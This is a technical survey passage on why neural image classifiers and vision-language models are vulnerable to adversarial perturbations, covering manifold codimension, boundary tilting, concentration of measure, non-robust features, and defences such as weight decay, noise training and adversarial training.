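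The amount of training data probably contributes as well. The Squiggles network was trained on 66 million examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With about 33,000 examples, the same network reached only 89.35% accuracy on Squiggles, which presumably would have left many more errors for an on-manifold attacker to find. The two sets of results could both be right, because a network trained on little data may have many adversarial examples both on and off the manifold, and much more data would mostly remove the ones on it.

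Kindermans and Staats don't expect noise training to protect image classifiers as well as it protected their drawing classifier. When they doubled the resolution of the drawings, the strongest on-manifold attack left accuracy at 98.62%, but the noise-trained network was slightly less robust to pixel changes of the same size per pixel. They also expect that classifiers trained on an ImageNet-like dataset with more and cleaner labels would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

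### Vision-language models

Two papers from 2026 look for similar effects in vision-language models. Both measure the network's internal representations, so "manifold" here means the region that the representations of clean images occupy, not a surface in pixel space.

In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP with L-infinity image perturbations of up to 8/255. CLIP converts images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that an image and its caption end up close together. The attacked embeddings had more of their squared length in the directions where clean embeddings have the least. They also lay further than clean embeddings from the subspace spanned by the clean embeddings' top ten principal components.

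This comparison doesn't control for chance. Clean embeddings have very little length in their least-used directions, so almost any disturbance will add to it. Suppose that embeddings have 1,000 dimensions and that the least-used half of the directions holds 1% of a clean embedding's squared length. A random displacement half as long as the embedding adds a quarter of the original squared length, half of which falls in the least-used directions. Their share of the total rises from 1% to about 11%, although the displacement isn't biased toward them.

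A control that adds random noise of the same size to the pixels would show how far the effect depends on the attack. The noise would probably move the embedding much less. A second control, moving the embeddings in random directions by the same distance as the attack does, would show whether the attack favours the least-used directions. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also found that the distributions of clean and attacked embeddings differed most along the leading principal components, especially the first 20, so the attacks don't move embeddings only in directions that clean images leave unused.

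Their theoretical argument assumes much of its conclusion. It models the attacker as maximising a distance that divides each squared component of the displacement by the clean variance in that direction. Such an attacker prefers low-variance directions by definition, whereas a real attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer. Their formula for the best attack also scales down every component of the embedding, the high-variance ones most, so the low-variance components make up a larger share of the result without growing.

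The method detects attacks well in many settings. On CLIP, a score based on the distance to the nearest clean embeddings separated clean from attacked images almost perfectly. On ALBEF, another vision-language model, the same score had an AUC of only 52% on ImageNet when the attack targeted the combined image and text representation. The AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked image above a random clean one, so 50% is guessing.

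When the attacker also tried to keep embeddings close to clean ones, the AUC on one collection of captioned photographs fell from 99.99% to 67.82% for CLIP and from 99.75% to 51.38% for ALBEF. Standard attacks leave the usual region of embedding space, but if these attacks still fool the models, an attacker can largely avoid doing so.

In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) studied the weight matrices of three models, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. Each matrix strengthens signals in some directions and almost erases them in others. They used an attack that pushes a model's internal representations away from those of the clean image, and measured how much of each representation lay along a matrix's ten weakest and ten strongest directions before and after the attack. In some layers of the multilayer perceptrons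 (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately), the attack increased the amount along the weakest directions, while the amount along the strongest stayed the same or fell. The effect did not appear in the attention layers.

Here too, a random disturbance could produce the same pattern. In a layer with 2,000 inputs, a random vector has 0.5% of its squared length in any ten directions. If training has concentrated the clean representations in the strongest directions, with little in the weakest, any disturbance will push both shares towards 0.5%. The measurement compares attacked images only with clean ones, not with images that have random noise of the same size.

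Stronger evidence that the weak directions matter comes from an attack built to steer representations towards them. A score measured the overlap in wording between Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions of each attacked image and the clean one. At an L-infinity limit of 0.005, about 1.3 of 255 pixel-value steps, the best existing attack reduced the overlap to 0.199 and the new one to 0.010. Steering towards the strongest directions caused only minor damage. On Gemma 3, the new attack's advantage was much smaller (0.221 against 0.228).

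These weak directions differ from the low-variance directions of boundary tilting. A tilted classifier is highly sensitive to low-variance directions, whereas a weight matrix is insensitive to its weakest ones. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues think the attack works because information about the image is lost in these weak directions. They did not measure whether the clean data uses the same directions. Their experiments therefore support a different mechanism, in which the attack hides the image's content from later layers.

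## Is the cause codimension, or high dimension as such?

Codimension is the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension, so nobody can change one of the three and hold both others fixed. An experimenter can add coordinates to the same data, make the data vary in more ways within the same space, or do both at the same rate. The explanations make different predictions in each case:

| Explanation | More coordinates, same intrinsic dimension | More intrinsic dimensions, same coordinates | Both rise together, same codimension |
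|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Easier to fool in L-infinity | No change | Easier to fool in L-infinity |
| Codimension | Easier | Harder | No change |
| Concentration of measure on the data manifold | No change | Easier | Easier |
| Distances between neighbours | No change | Easier | Easier |

In the boundary tilting account, dimension alone does not determine the outcome, which depends on whether training tilts the boundary into the new directions. The codimension row is also simplified, since a manifold with more intrinsic dimensions needs more training points to cover it.

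Haldar and colleagues ran the first two tests on simulated clusters, and both results fit the codimension row. They also proved that for two-layer ReLU networks, the gap between the two dimensions makes off-manifold attacks easier without affecting accuracy on new samples from the same distribution. Tests on images are harder to interpret.

### Enlarging images

Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s, filling in the new pixels by interpolation. The L2 perturbation needed to fool a linear classifier grew by almost the same factor as the image width. They concluded that high-dimensional problems are not necessarily more prone to adversarial examples.

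Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, seem to have found the opposite. They shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so that the content stayed the same. Their three datasets include one of 30 kinds of food and one of pictures made by ten image generators, where the task is to name the generator. For each size, they trained four kinds of network, each undefended and with three defences, and recorded the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this change fell about 6-fold between 64 and 400 pixels on the food pictures and more than 20-fold on the generated ones.

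The two studies used different units, so the table converts both to L2 length and to the typical (root-mean-square) change per value. The L2 length of a perturbation is its root-mean-square change times the square root of the number of values in the picture. A grey digit has 28² or 200² values, and a colour picture has three times the square of its width.

| Classifier and images | Width | L2 perturbation | Typical change per value, in steps out of 255 |
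|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, handwritten 3s and 7s | 28 → 200 | 4.6 → 31 | 42 → 40 |
| ResNet-50, food | 64 → 400 | 0.41 → 0.91 | 0.94 → 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, food | 64 → 400 | 2.0 → 5.2 | 4.5 → 1.9 |
| ResNet-50, generated pictures | 64 → 400 | 0.29 → 0.16 | 0.67 → 0.06 |

The larger food pictures needed longer L2 perturbations, as the larger digits did. But the length grew only 2.2-fold and 2.6-fold while the width grew 6.25-fold, so the change per value fell. On the generated pictures, the L2 length itself fell by almost half. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the units used to measure perturbations, but a real difference remains.

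The linear classifier is a special case because interpolation stretches the distance between the class means in proportion to the width, and strong regularisation kept the deviation angle small. Tanay and Griffin mention that less regularisation would have lowered the error rate. The results on digits therefore show that extra coordinates do no harm to a classifier that doesn't tilt into them, but they are little evidence about networks that might tilt.

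A 400-pixel photograph also contains textures that are missing at 64 pixels, whereas interpolated pixels add no information. A network can use these textures to classify, and an attacker can change them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest on the generated pictures because that task relies on weaker cues. Their larger pictures also tended to give higher accuracy on clean images, which is consistent with networks using the extra textures.

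The results for one of their models complicate the idea that the size of the network's input is what matters. The model resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before passing it to a frozen CLIP encoder, so the encoder's input always has 150,528 values. The mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version on food images still fell by a factor of 6.5 as the attacker could set more values and so add finer detail.

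### Two spheres with codimension one

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies high-dimensional data without high codimension. Its two classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Each sphere has 499 intrinsic dimensions, so its codimension is 1.

They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points and found no errors on 20 million more. Then they attacked it with a version of projected gradient descent that returns the point to its sphere after every step. Every point on the inner sphere belongs to the inner class, so a successful attack there finds an error on the data manifold.

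The attack succeeded. The nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With 100 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error it found was about 0.7, and with fewer than 100 the attack found no errors, though there may have been some.

To see how such errors arise, Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. After rotating the coordinates, it computes a weighted sum of their squares, α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + ..., and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point correctly only if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned weights that all fell in this range. With a million examples, most of the 500 weights fell outside it (the paper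 gives both 325 and 394), yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points.

Suppose that half of the weights are 1.1 and half are 0.5. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in the coordinates with each weight, so the high and low weights offset each other, the sum is close to 0.8, and the classifier is right. It is wrong only if more than five sixths of the squared length lies in the coordinates with weight 1.1. The chance of that for a random point is below one in 10^30, but an attacker can reach such a point by rotating a typical point 21° along the sphere, which moves it a distance of 0.36.

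High codimension is therefore not necessary for errors to lie close to almost every data point. The experiment also differs from the image case in how close the errors are compared with the gap between classes. The spheres are only 0.3 apart, so even an ideal boundary halfway between them is 0.15 from every point if the attacker may leave the sphere, and the errors on the sphere are no closer than that. With photographs, the classifier's boundary is far closer to an image than any picture of another class is.

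A classifier can also be robust despite this geometry. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for the spheres using distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from those on the inner one. A threshold slightly above 1.41 separates the two cases, and a small perturbation doesn't move a point from one case to the other. The paper also reports that it is extremely difficult to train standard networks to be robust on this dataset when the dimension is large.

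### Concentration of measure

Gilmer and colleagues explain the short distances with a property of high-dimensional spheres called concentration of measure. Nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. This is because the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045.

If a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, its errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap around one pole. To hold 1% of the surface, the cap must extend to within 2.33/√500, or 0.10, of the equator, near which most points lie. So the average distance to an error is at most about 0.10 for any classifier with this error rate. In general, the limit is about z/√n, where n is the dimension and z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with a probability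 equal to the error rate. Doubling the limit from 0.10 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about 2 in a million.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks on the spheres, from the simple quadratic network to an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters. At each error rate, the measured distance was close to this limit. The networks were therefore about as robust as the geometry permits at their error rates, and on this dataset they could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

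They then found that MNIST behaves differently. They made up a set of errors by cutting off 1% of the digits with a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variance. The average distance to that set was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than the error rate alone requires. When they cut across a low-variance direction instead, the set contained only 0.01% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 0.084.

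This last comparison is boundary tilting in another form. A sphere has the same variance in every direction, so the position of the cap makes no difference. MNIST varies more in some directions than in others, so a boundary across a narrow direction can have a hundredth of the errors of one across a wide direction and still be almost 80 times closer to the data.

### Why images may not meet the assumptions

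Other theorems apply the same idea to the whole space of images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate one by Shafahi and colleagues, which treats each class as a cloud spread over the cube of all valid pixel values. Let U be the highest density of the cloud, where 1 is the density of a cloud spread evenly over the cube. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, then the share of that class which it either misclassifies or can be made to misclassify with an L2 perturbation of length ε is at least

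1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is 99.3%, in any number of dimensions and for any classifier.

A data manifold with positive codimension has no volume, so its density, and therefore U, is infinite and the bound is vacuous. The theorem is informative only if images occupy some volume, contrary to the assumption behind the codimension explanation. Real images have some noise, which gives them volume, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much. For each class they found the principal components, measured how far the images extend along each one, and multiplied these lengths to get the volume of a box that contains the class.

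For vegetable seeds, another of the datasets, the typical side of the box (the geometric mean) was about 0.45 at 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96, on a scale where the full pixel range is 1. With 3,072 sides, a typical side of 0.45 gives a volume of around 10^−1067, so U is at least about 10^1067. The bound is therefore informative only for perturbations that change a typical value by half of its range. In most cases, the attacks in the study changed values by less than a fiftieth of that range.

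These volumes are rough estimates. To measure the box, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had to make about 100 altered copies of each seed photograph, using flips, crops and filters, and 300 originals per class are unlikely to cover every way a seed photograph can look. But the conclusion would hold even if every side were twice as long, because the perturbation would still have to change a typical value by 47 steps out of 255. The sides shrink because the directions added by finer resolution mostly have low variance.

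A small volume removes one argument that adversarial examples are inevitable. It doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must also be far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider too hard to check for real images.

Zero volume doesn't rule out Gilmer and colleagues' argument either, since a sphere has no volume and errors on it are still close to the data. Low intrinsic dimension does weaken the argument. If CIFAR-10 images lay on a sphere with 26 dimensions, a classifier with a 1% error rate could have an average distance from an image to the nearest error of about 0.46 times the radius. With a pixel standard deviation of 0.25, the radius would be about 13.9 and the distance 6.3, while attacks on ordinary networks need at most 0.5. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain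 adversarial examples in practice by itself.

### Distances between neighbours

In *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2021) derive vulnerability from intrinsic dimension without using a classifier. They ask how far an attacker must move a point to change its rank among the neighbours in a search system that returns the stored items closest to a query.

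Their measure is local intrinsic dimension, the neighbour-counting dimension taken around one particular point. If it is ℓ, the distance to the k-th neighbour grows like k^(1/ℓ). To turn the neighbour of rank k into one of rank j, the attacker must move it towards the query by about

1 − (j/k)^(1/ℓ)

of its distance. To make the 100th neighbour the nearest one, this share is 90% if ℓ is 2, 37% if ℓ is 10, 16% if ℓ is 26 and under 5% if ℓ is 100. In many dimensions, the 100th neighbour is hardly farther away than the first.

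Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, corrects the theorem, which he had co-authored. Under the original theorem, any perturbation slightly larger than this amount is sure to succeed. Furon derived the full probability distribution and found that such a perturbation succeeds only with some probability. By his formula, an attacker who moves the 100th neighbour by exactly the stated share makes it the nearest only 37% of the time. The main conclusion still holds, because the whole distribution shifts towards zero as ℓ grows.

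Furon tested the distribution on six large datasets and found a close fit. The local intrinsic dimension was often above 30 for CIFAR and ImageNet images, represented by 2,048 ResNet-50 features, and often below 5 for three datasets with about 100 coordinates. Across the six datasets, the local intrinsic dimension was only weakly related to the number of coordinates.

This theory predicts that a higher intrinsic dimension makes an attack easier, yet Haldar and colleagues' networks became more robust when the intrinsic dimension rose inside a fixed space. The two results concern different systems. Directions in which the data doesn't vary cancel out when a system compares distances, but a network can have weights on them, and raising the intrinsic dimension leaves fewer of them. The theory also concerns changes in neighbour rank, which don't always change the class. A cat picture keeps its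 label when it moves past 99 other cats, so for classification the theory matters mainly where neighbours of different classes are almost equally close.

### The dimension of what a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues also attribute the problem to high dimension, but they mean the dimension of a region defined by the network. This region contains the inputs that the network confidently assigns to a class. They call it a perceptual manifold, although it need not be a thin surface like the data manifold. They argue that training can change the dimension of this region, whereas the ambient dimension is fixed and the data dimension is low.

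The codimension argument starts from the thousands of directions that lead away from the images. Salvatore and colleagues also ask how far the network's "cat" region extends along those directions. For their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region spans about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, so its codimension is only about 12.

A robust network's cat region can be thicker than the data. It must contain every image within, say, 0.5 of a cat, and this tubular neighbourhood extends in all 3,072 directions. But the participation ratio, used here to measure dimension, weights each direction by its variance. If cats have a total variance of 192 spread over 10 directions, thickening them by 0.5 adds at most 0.25 to that total and leaves the ratio at about 10. A ratio of 3,060 means that the region extends roughly equally far in every direction.

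The pattern holds beyond CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the class regions of an ordinary ResNet-50 spanned over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while the photographs spanned about 20. CLIP's regions for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" spanned more than 135,000. A caption of random letters gave the same result, so the dimension of these regions depends little on what the caption means.

Among the 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the most robust ones had regions of about 250 dimensions, still far above the 10 or so of real images. For a few classes in these networks, the regions had between 80 and 140 dimensions, and the search from random noise ended in recognisable horses, dogs and deer. In all other cases, it mostly ended in something that looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues also checked that distances measured from noise track those measured from photographs, although the distances from photographs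 were slightly shorter.

One network, with a robust accuracy of 43%, fits this explanation less well because its class regions spanned from 1,397 to 3,016 dimensions, depending on the class. A network can evidently become considerably more robust while at least some of its regions remain almost full-dimensional.

The dimension of a class's region doesn't by itself determine how close the region comes to a given image. On PLANES, the flat boundary halfway between the two squares gives each class half of the space, which is a full-dimensional region, yet the classifier withstands every perturbation shorter than 1. The ellipsoid in Salvatore and colleagues' model has a random centre, so it lies near a given image only by chance, whereas the distance to a real classifier's region depends on where training puts the boundary.

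The claim that every image lies close to every class has independent support. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked their most robust food classifiers, the average L2 perturbation needed to force a chosen wrong class was 1.9 times as long as the one needed to force any wrong class at 64 pixels, and 1.6 times as long at 400. They found no pair of classes for which the targeted attack was infeasible.

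### Non-robust features

These accounts all treat the network's sensitivity as a mistake. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it often comes from using the data sensibly. Images contain patterns that predict the class very well but that people don't notice and a small perturbation can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them.

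Low-variance directions are a natural place for such features. Suppose one class averages −0.01 along some direction and the other +0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each. A classifier that uses only this direction gets 97.7% of images right, and a shift of 0.02 moves a typical image of one class to the average of the other. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, tilting the boundary towards this direction produces type 1 adversarial examples, because the tilt lowers the error rate. There can be no feature in a direction where the data don't vary at all. The accounts therefore differ most clearly on leftover weights and overfitted noise, which don't help classification.

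Ilyas and colleagues at MIT trained a network on perturbed images with wrong-looking labels, and it learned to classify ordinary images. This couldn't work if the perturbations lay entirely in flat directions, because ordinary images all have the same value there and the network would have learned nothing that helps tell them apart. But a small on-manifold part can be enough. The linear classifier with a weight of 1 on one useful direction and 0.1 on each of 3,000 flat ones has adversarial perturbations that are 97% off the manifold by squared length. If every image is perturbed towards a random target class and labelled as that class, the original content averages out, so the two new class means differ only by the perturbation. A nearest centroid classifier trained on these images ends up with the first classifier's weight vector and labels every ordinary image correctly.

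The result depends on the training method. On the same data, a classifier that maximised its margin would put all its weight on the flat directions, which separate the altered images perfectly, and would be useless on ordinary images. The experiment therefore rules out purely off-manifold perturbations, but not perturbations that mix on-manifold and off-manifold components.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* describes a second version, in which the target depends on the true class, so all cats might be labelled "dog". The visible content is now consistently paired with the wrong label. In the linear example, a nearest centroid classifier would learn that content and misclassify every ordinary image, unless the perturbations were very large. This version is the stricter test, because a network that generalises to ordinary images after this training must have relied heavily on the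 perturbations.

The opposite experiment also supports the explanation based on features. Ilyas and colleagues used a trained model to extract a version of the dataset meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a network with some robustness. Weights left over from initialization should have been just as harmful to this network, because the altered images have as many pixels as the originals. But the new images may also reflect other biases of the model that produced them.

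Salvatore and colleagues object that reliance on particular features can't explain why the whole class region shrinks in robust networks. The objection is weak because adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction that the allowed perturbations can reach, including directions without any feature.

Researchers also disagree about what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone, and concludes that they are not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* accepts that such features exist but calls perturbations that exploit only one model's blind spots "adversarial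 bugs".

The resolution experiments suggest a way to separate the accounts. Someone could take photographs at 64 pixels, enlarge them to 400 by interpolation, and train one group of deep networks on these and another on genuine 400-pixel versions. Both sets of images have 480,000 coordinates, but only the genuine ones contain new fine detail. If the two groups were equally easy to fool, the extra coordinates would be the cause. If only the group trained on genuine images were easier to fool than networks trained at 64 pixels, the likelier cause would be fragile features in the detail. The closest experiment so far is by Haldar and colleagues, who added grey borders around MNIST digits. The borders added no information and still made networks somewhat easier to fool, so features can't be the whole explanation there.

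## What happens when off-manifold directions are constrained?

If sensitivity to off-manifold directions makes a network easy to fool, removing that sensitivity should make it harder to fool. Distances measured by Shamir and colleagues suggest by how much. Their CIFAR-10 classifier changed its answer after an average L2 perturbation of 0.30, or 1.87 when the attacker had to move along their approximation of the manifold. A remedy that removed the whole normal gradient and changed nothing else would therefore increase the average distance to the boundary about sixfold. On MNIST, the distance would rise from 1.01 to 3.68. A larger gain would mean that the remedy had also changed how the network separates the data.

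### Smaller initial weights

When the data lie in a flat subspace, the weights perpendicular to it keep their starting values, so the simplest remedy is to start with smaller ones. Melamed and colleagues prove how much this helps in their two-layer network. If every first-layer weight starts from a normal distribution with standard deviation β, the normal gradient at an input on the subspace is at most

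β × √(2aℓ/m),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), where a of the m units are active and ℓ is the codimension. Their lower bound generalises to exactly half this value. The normal gradient is thus proportional to β, to within a factor of two.

For CIFAR-10, the standard β of 1/√d is 0.018. Reducing β to 1/(d√2), or 0.00023, limits the normal gradient to at most 1/√d. A perturbation perpendicular to the data would then need a length of about √d to bring a score of around 1 to zero. That is about the length of an image whose coordinates have a typical size of 1.

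The gain has an upper limit because the attacker can still move along the data. The table uses the earlier example, in which the data has 98 dimensions in a space of 3,072, half the units are active and the score is 3. It is based on the assumptions that the slope stays constant and that the gradient along the data is 0.5 regardless of the starting weights.

| Starting weights divided by | Normal gradient | L2 distance off the subspace | L2 distance along the subspace | Shortest L2 distance |
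|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 43 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 78 | 0.0089 | 340 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

After a tenfold reduction, there is almost nothing left to gain. (The last off-subspace distance is longer than any perturbation that keeps pixel values valid.)

Melamed and colleagues tested this on a three-layer network, dividing the starting weights of the first layer by larger and larger factors. They used random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a space of 784 dimensions, and MNIST digits projected onto their first 32 principal components, so each dataset lay exactly in a flat subspace. After training, they attacked 200 random points without restriction, along the subspace only, and perpendicular to it only. Smaller starting weights increased the distance to the boundary for the unrestricted and perpendicular attacks but barely changed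 it for the attack along the subspace.

This matches the pattern predicted in the table, in a network deeper than the theorem covers. But flattening the digits removed the directions in which the data vary only a little, which are where an overfitted boundary would tilt. The experiment therefore confirms the account of leftover weights but does not show how much those weights matter on unaltered images.

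Small starting weights can also slow training, as He et al. show for deep linear networks. If the overall weight vector of an L-layer network starts with length ε, the training time it needs to move by ε/2 is at least proportional to ε^(2/L − 1). With ten layers, starting 100 times closer to zero raises this minimum about 40-fold. With two layers the exponent is zero, so the minimum doesn't depend on ε. In one simulation with ten layers, the weights started far from zero, drifted towards it and stayed there for about 60,000 iterations before moving on.

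### Penalising the weights

An L2 penalty shrinks the leftover weights during training. The loss has zero gradient with respect to them, so a step of size η with penalty strength λ multiplies them by 1 − ηλ. After T steps they have been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T, and Melamed and colleagues prove that the bound on the normal gradient shrinks by the same factor. On CIFAR-10, matching the small starting weights above would take a 78-fold reduction. They also plotted the boundaries of networks trained on a few points along a line or on a plane. With either remedy, the boundary ended up almost perpendicular to the data, including in a five-layer network in which training changed every layer.

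Common training settings come close to that reduction. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, each step removes 0.005% of a leftover weight, and the 78,000 steps of an ordinary CIFAR-10 run shrink it about 50-fold. Most training programs lower the step size over time, which weakens the effect. Most also use momentum, which carries over part of each previous step and can strengthen the effect about tenfold.

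Networks trained with such settings should therefore have little leftover weight in any exactly flat direction, but standard attacks still fool them on nearly every image. So either leftover weights contribute little to the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers, or they lie in directions that are not flat enough for this argument to apply. The modest gains from weight decay that Galloway, Tanay and Taylor found on CIFAR-10 are consistent with either explanation.

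### Noise in the normal directions

A third remedy is to add noise to the training inputs, so that training adjusts the network's weights in directions normal to the data manifold. He et al. calculate how many examples this takes in linear regression.

As explained earlier, chance correlations between the target and noise of size σ in a sample of N examples lead to a normal weight of about

1 / (σ√N).

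To keep this normal weight near 1, N has to grow like 1/σ². When σ is 0.01, that takes about 10,000 examples. A weight of 1 is still harmful, because the boundary tilts by 45° if the weight on the useful coordinate is also 1. Reducing the normal weight to 0.1 takes 100 times as many examples.

The noise also has to remove the starting weight, which gradient descent does at a rate proportional to σ². The last column of the table assumes a step size of 1.

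| Noise (σ) | Examples for a normal weight of about 1 | Examples for about 0.1 | Steps until the starting weight falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 230 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million | 23,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 100 million | 2.3 million |

These figures are for one normal direction. With ℓ of them, the chance weights have a combined length of about √ℓ / (σ√N), so the number of examples must also grow in proportion to the codimension, which has no such direct effect in the nearest neighbour theorem. For 2,974 normal directions and noise of 0.01, keeping the combined length near 1 takes about 30 million examples. In experiments with ReLU networks, He and colleagues report that controlling the normal gradient takes far more data than in the linear case.

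The slow convergence makes it hard to know when to stop training. If σ√N is much smaller than 1, the weights that minimise the loss are large, and stopping early avoids them. If it is much larger than 1, those weights are small, but stopping early leaves the starting weights in place. In one experiment with σ = 0.05 and N = 4,000, where σ√N is about 3, a six-layer linear network learned the weights along the data quickly but the normal weights slowly. Training on small random batches, which can in theory speed up learning in the slowest directions, did not remove the problem.

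Training programs can also draw new noise every time they use an image, and N then counts the draws rather than the images. With enough draws, training minimises the loss averaged over the noise. For a linear model with squared error, this average equals the loss without noise plus an L2 penalty, which is σ² times the squared length of the weights on the noisy coordinates.

### What noise costs and how much it protects

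Nobody knows the normal directions of photographs, so in practice the noise goes into every pixel. In a linear regression, noise of size σ in all directions multiplies the weight on a principal component with variance s² by

s² / (s² + σ²).

If CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical direction among the top 98 has a variance of about 1.76, and a typical one among the bottom 2,856 has about 0.0034. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 keeps 99.6% of the weight on the high-variance direction and 34% of the weight on the low-variance one. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 keeps 97% and 5%. Noise therefore rotates the boundary away from low-variance directions, which is what boundary tilting suggests a remedy should do. But it also lowers accuracy if those directions carry information about the class.

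He and colleagues point out a further problem with curved manifolds, where uniform noise can make the labelled data inconsistent. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and the label depends on the angle. Noise of 0.5 in the radial direction, which is normal to the circle, pushes some points past the centre, where they mix with points from the opposite side with a different label. Purely normal noise can't do this on a flat subspace, because it leaves each point's position along the subspace unchanged.

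Simple geometry gives an estimate of how much protection to expect from noise. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image and its boundary is flat nearby. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the boundary is 2.33σ from the image, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. For the network that Kindermans and Staats trained on drawings of curves with noise of standard deviation 0.08, this estimate gives a distance of 0.19, although the noise has a length of about 4.8. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would increase the distance only to 0.38.

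Their results fit this estimate. The network withstood most attacks of length 0.15, but attacks remained much more effective than random noise of the same length. Kindermans and Staats partly explain this with a related theorem that if random noise often causes errors at some distance, there are also errors at shorter distances that noise is unlikely to hit.

The estimate depends on σ but not on the number of pixels, so the protection shrinks relative to the size of the image as images get larger. On drawings twice as wide, at 120 pixels, a noise-trained network kept 96.50% accuracy under attacks of length 0.15. Attacks on these drawings need a length of 0.30 to make the same change per pixel as before. Under those attacks accuracy was 88.52%, compared with 92.84% for the smaller drawings at the same change per pixel.

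A CIFAR-10 classifier with a 1% error rate in noise would need σ of about 0.21 to withstand an L2 attack of 0.5, which is almost as large as the typical variation of the pixels. Kindermans and Staats note that in earlier work by others, noise training protected CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks much less than it protected networks on their curves.

### Adversarial training as the removal of tilt

For a linear classifier, the strongest L2 attack of size ε lowers the score of the correct class by exactly ε times the length of the weight vector. In the earlier example, with a weight of 1 on one useful direction and 0.1 on each of 3,000 flat ones, the weight vector has a length of 5.57. An attack of size 0.5 therefore lowers the score of a class mean from 1 to −1.78, and the mean is misclassified. Without the flat weights, the score would drop only to 0.5. Adversarial training therefore reduces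 tilt by penalizing the flat weights, which ordinary training does not penalize.

If the attacks are strong enough that every training image contributes to the hinge loss, the total loss is lowest when the images' average distance from the boundary is greatest. By Tanay and Griffin's formula, this happens when the deviation angle is zero. Strong adversarial training of a linear classifier therefore leads to the nearest centroid classifier, as strong L2 regularisation does. In a ReLU network, adversarial training can also change the leftover weights normal to the data subspace, because attacked inputs don't lie in that subspace.

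Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjectured that in deep networks, too, adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along directions in which the data vary little. They wanted to explain why the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like recognisable parts of images. The gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so removing this tilt should bring the gradient closer to the data manifold.

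They tested the conjecture on points from two normal distributions in the plane. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network learned a boundary tilted along the low-variance direction, and its adversarial examples lay away from the data. Adversarial training reduced the tilt, and a stronger attack during training reduced it further, until the perturbations moved points towards the other class.

They could not measure the tilt directly for images, so they trained a generative model on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, passed every adversarial example through its encoder and decoder, and measured the L2 distance between the example and its reconstruction. On all three datasets, adversarial examples were closer to their reconstructions for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary networks, and stronger training attacks reduced the distance further.

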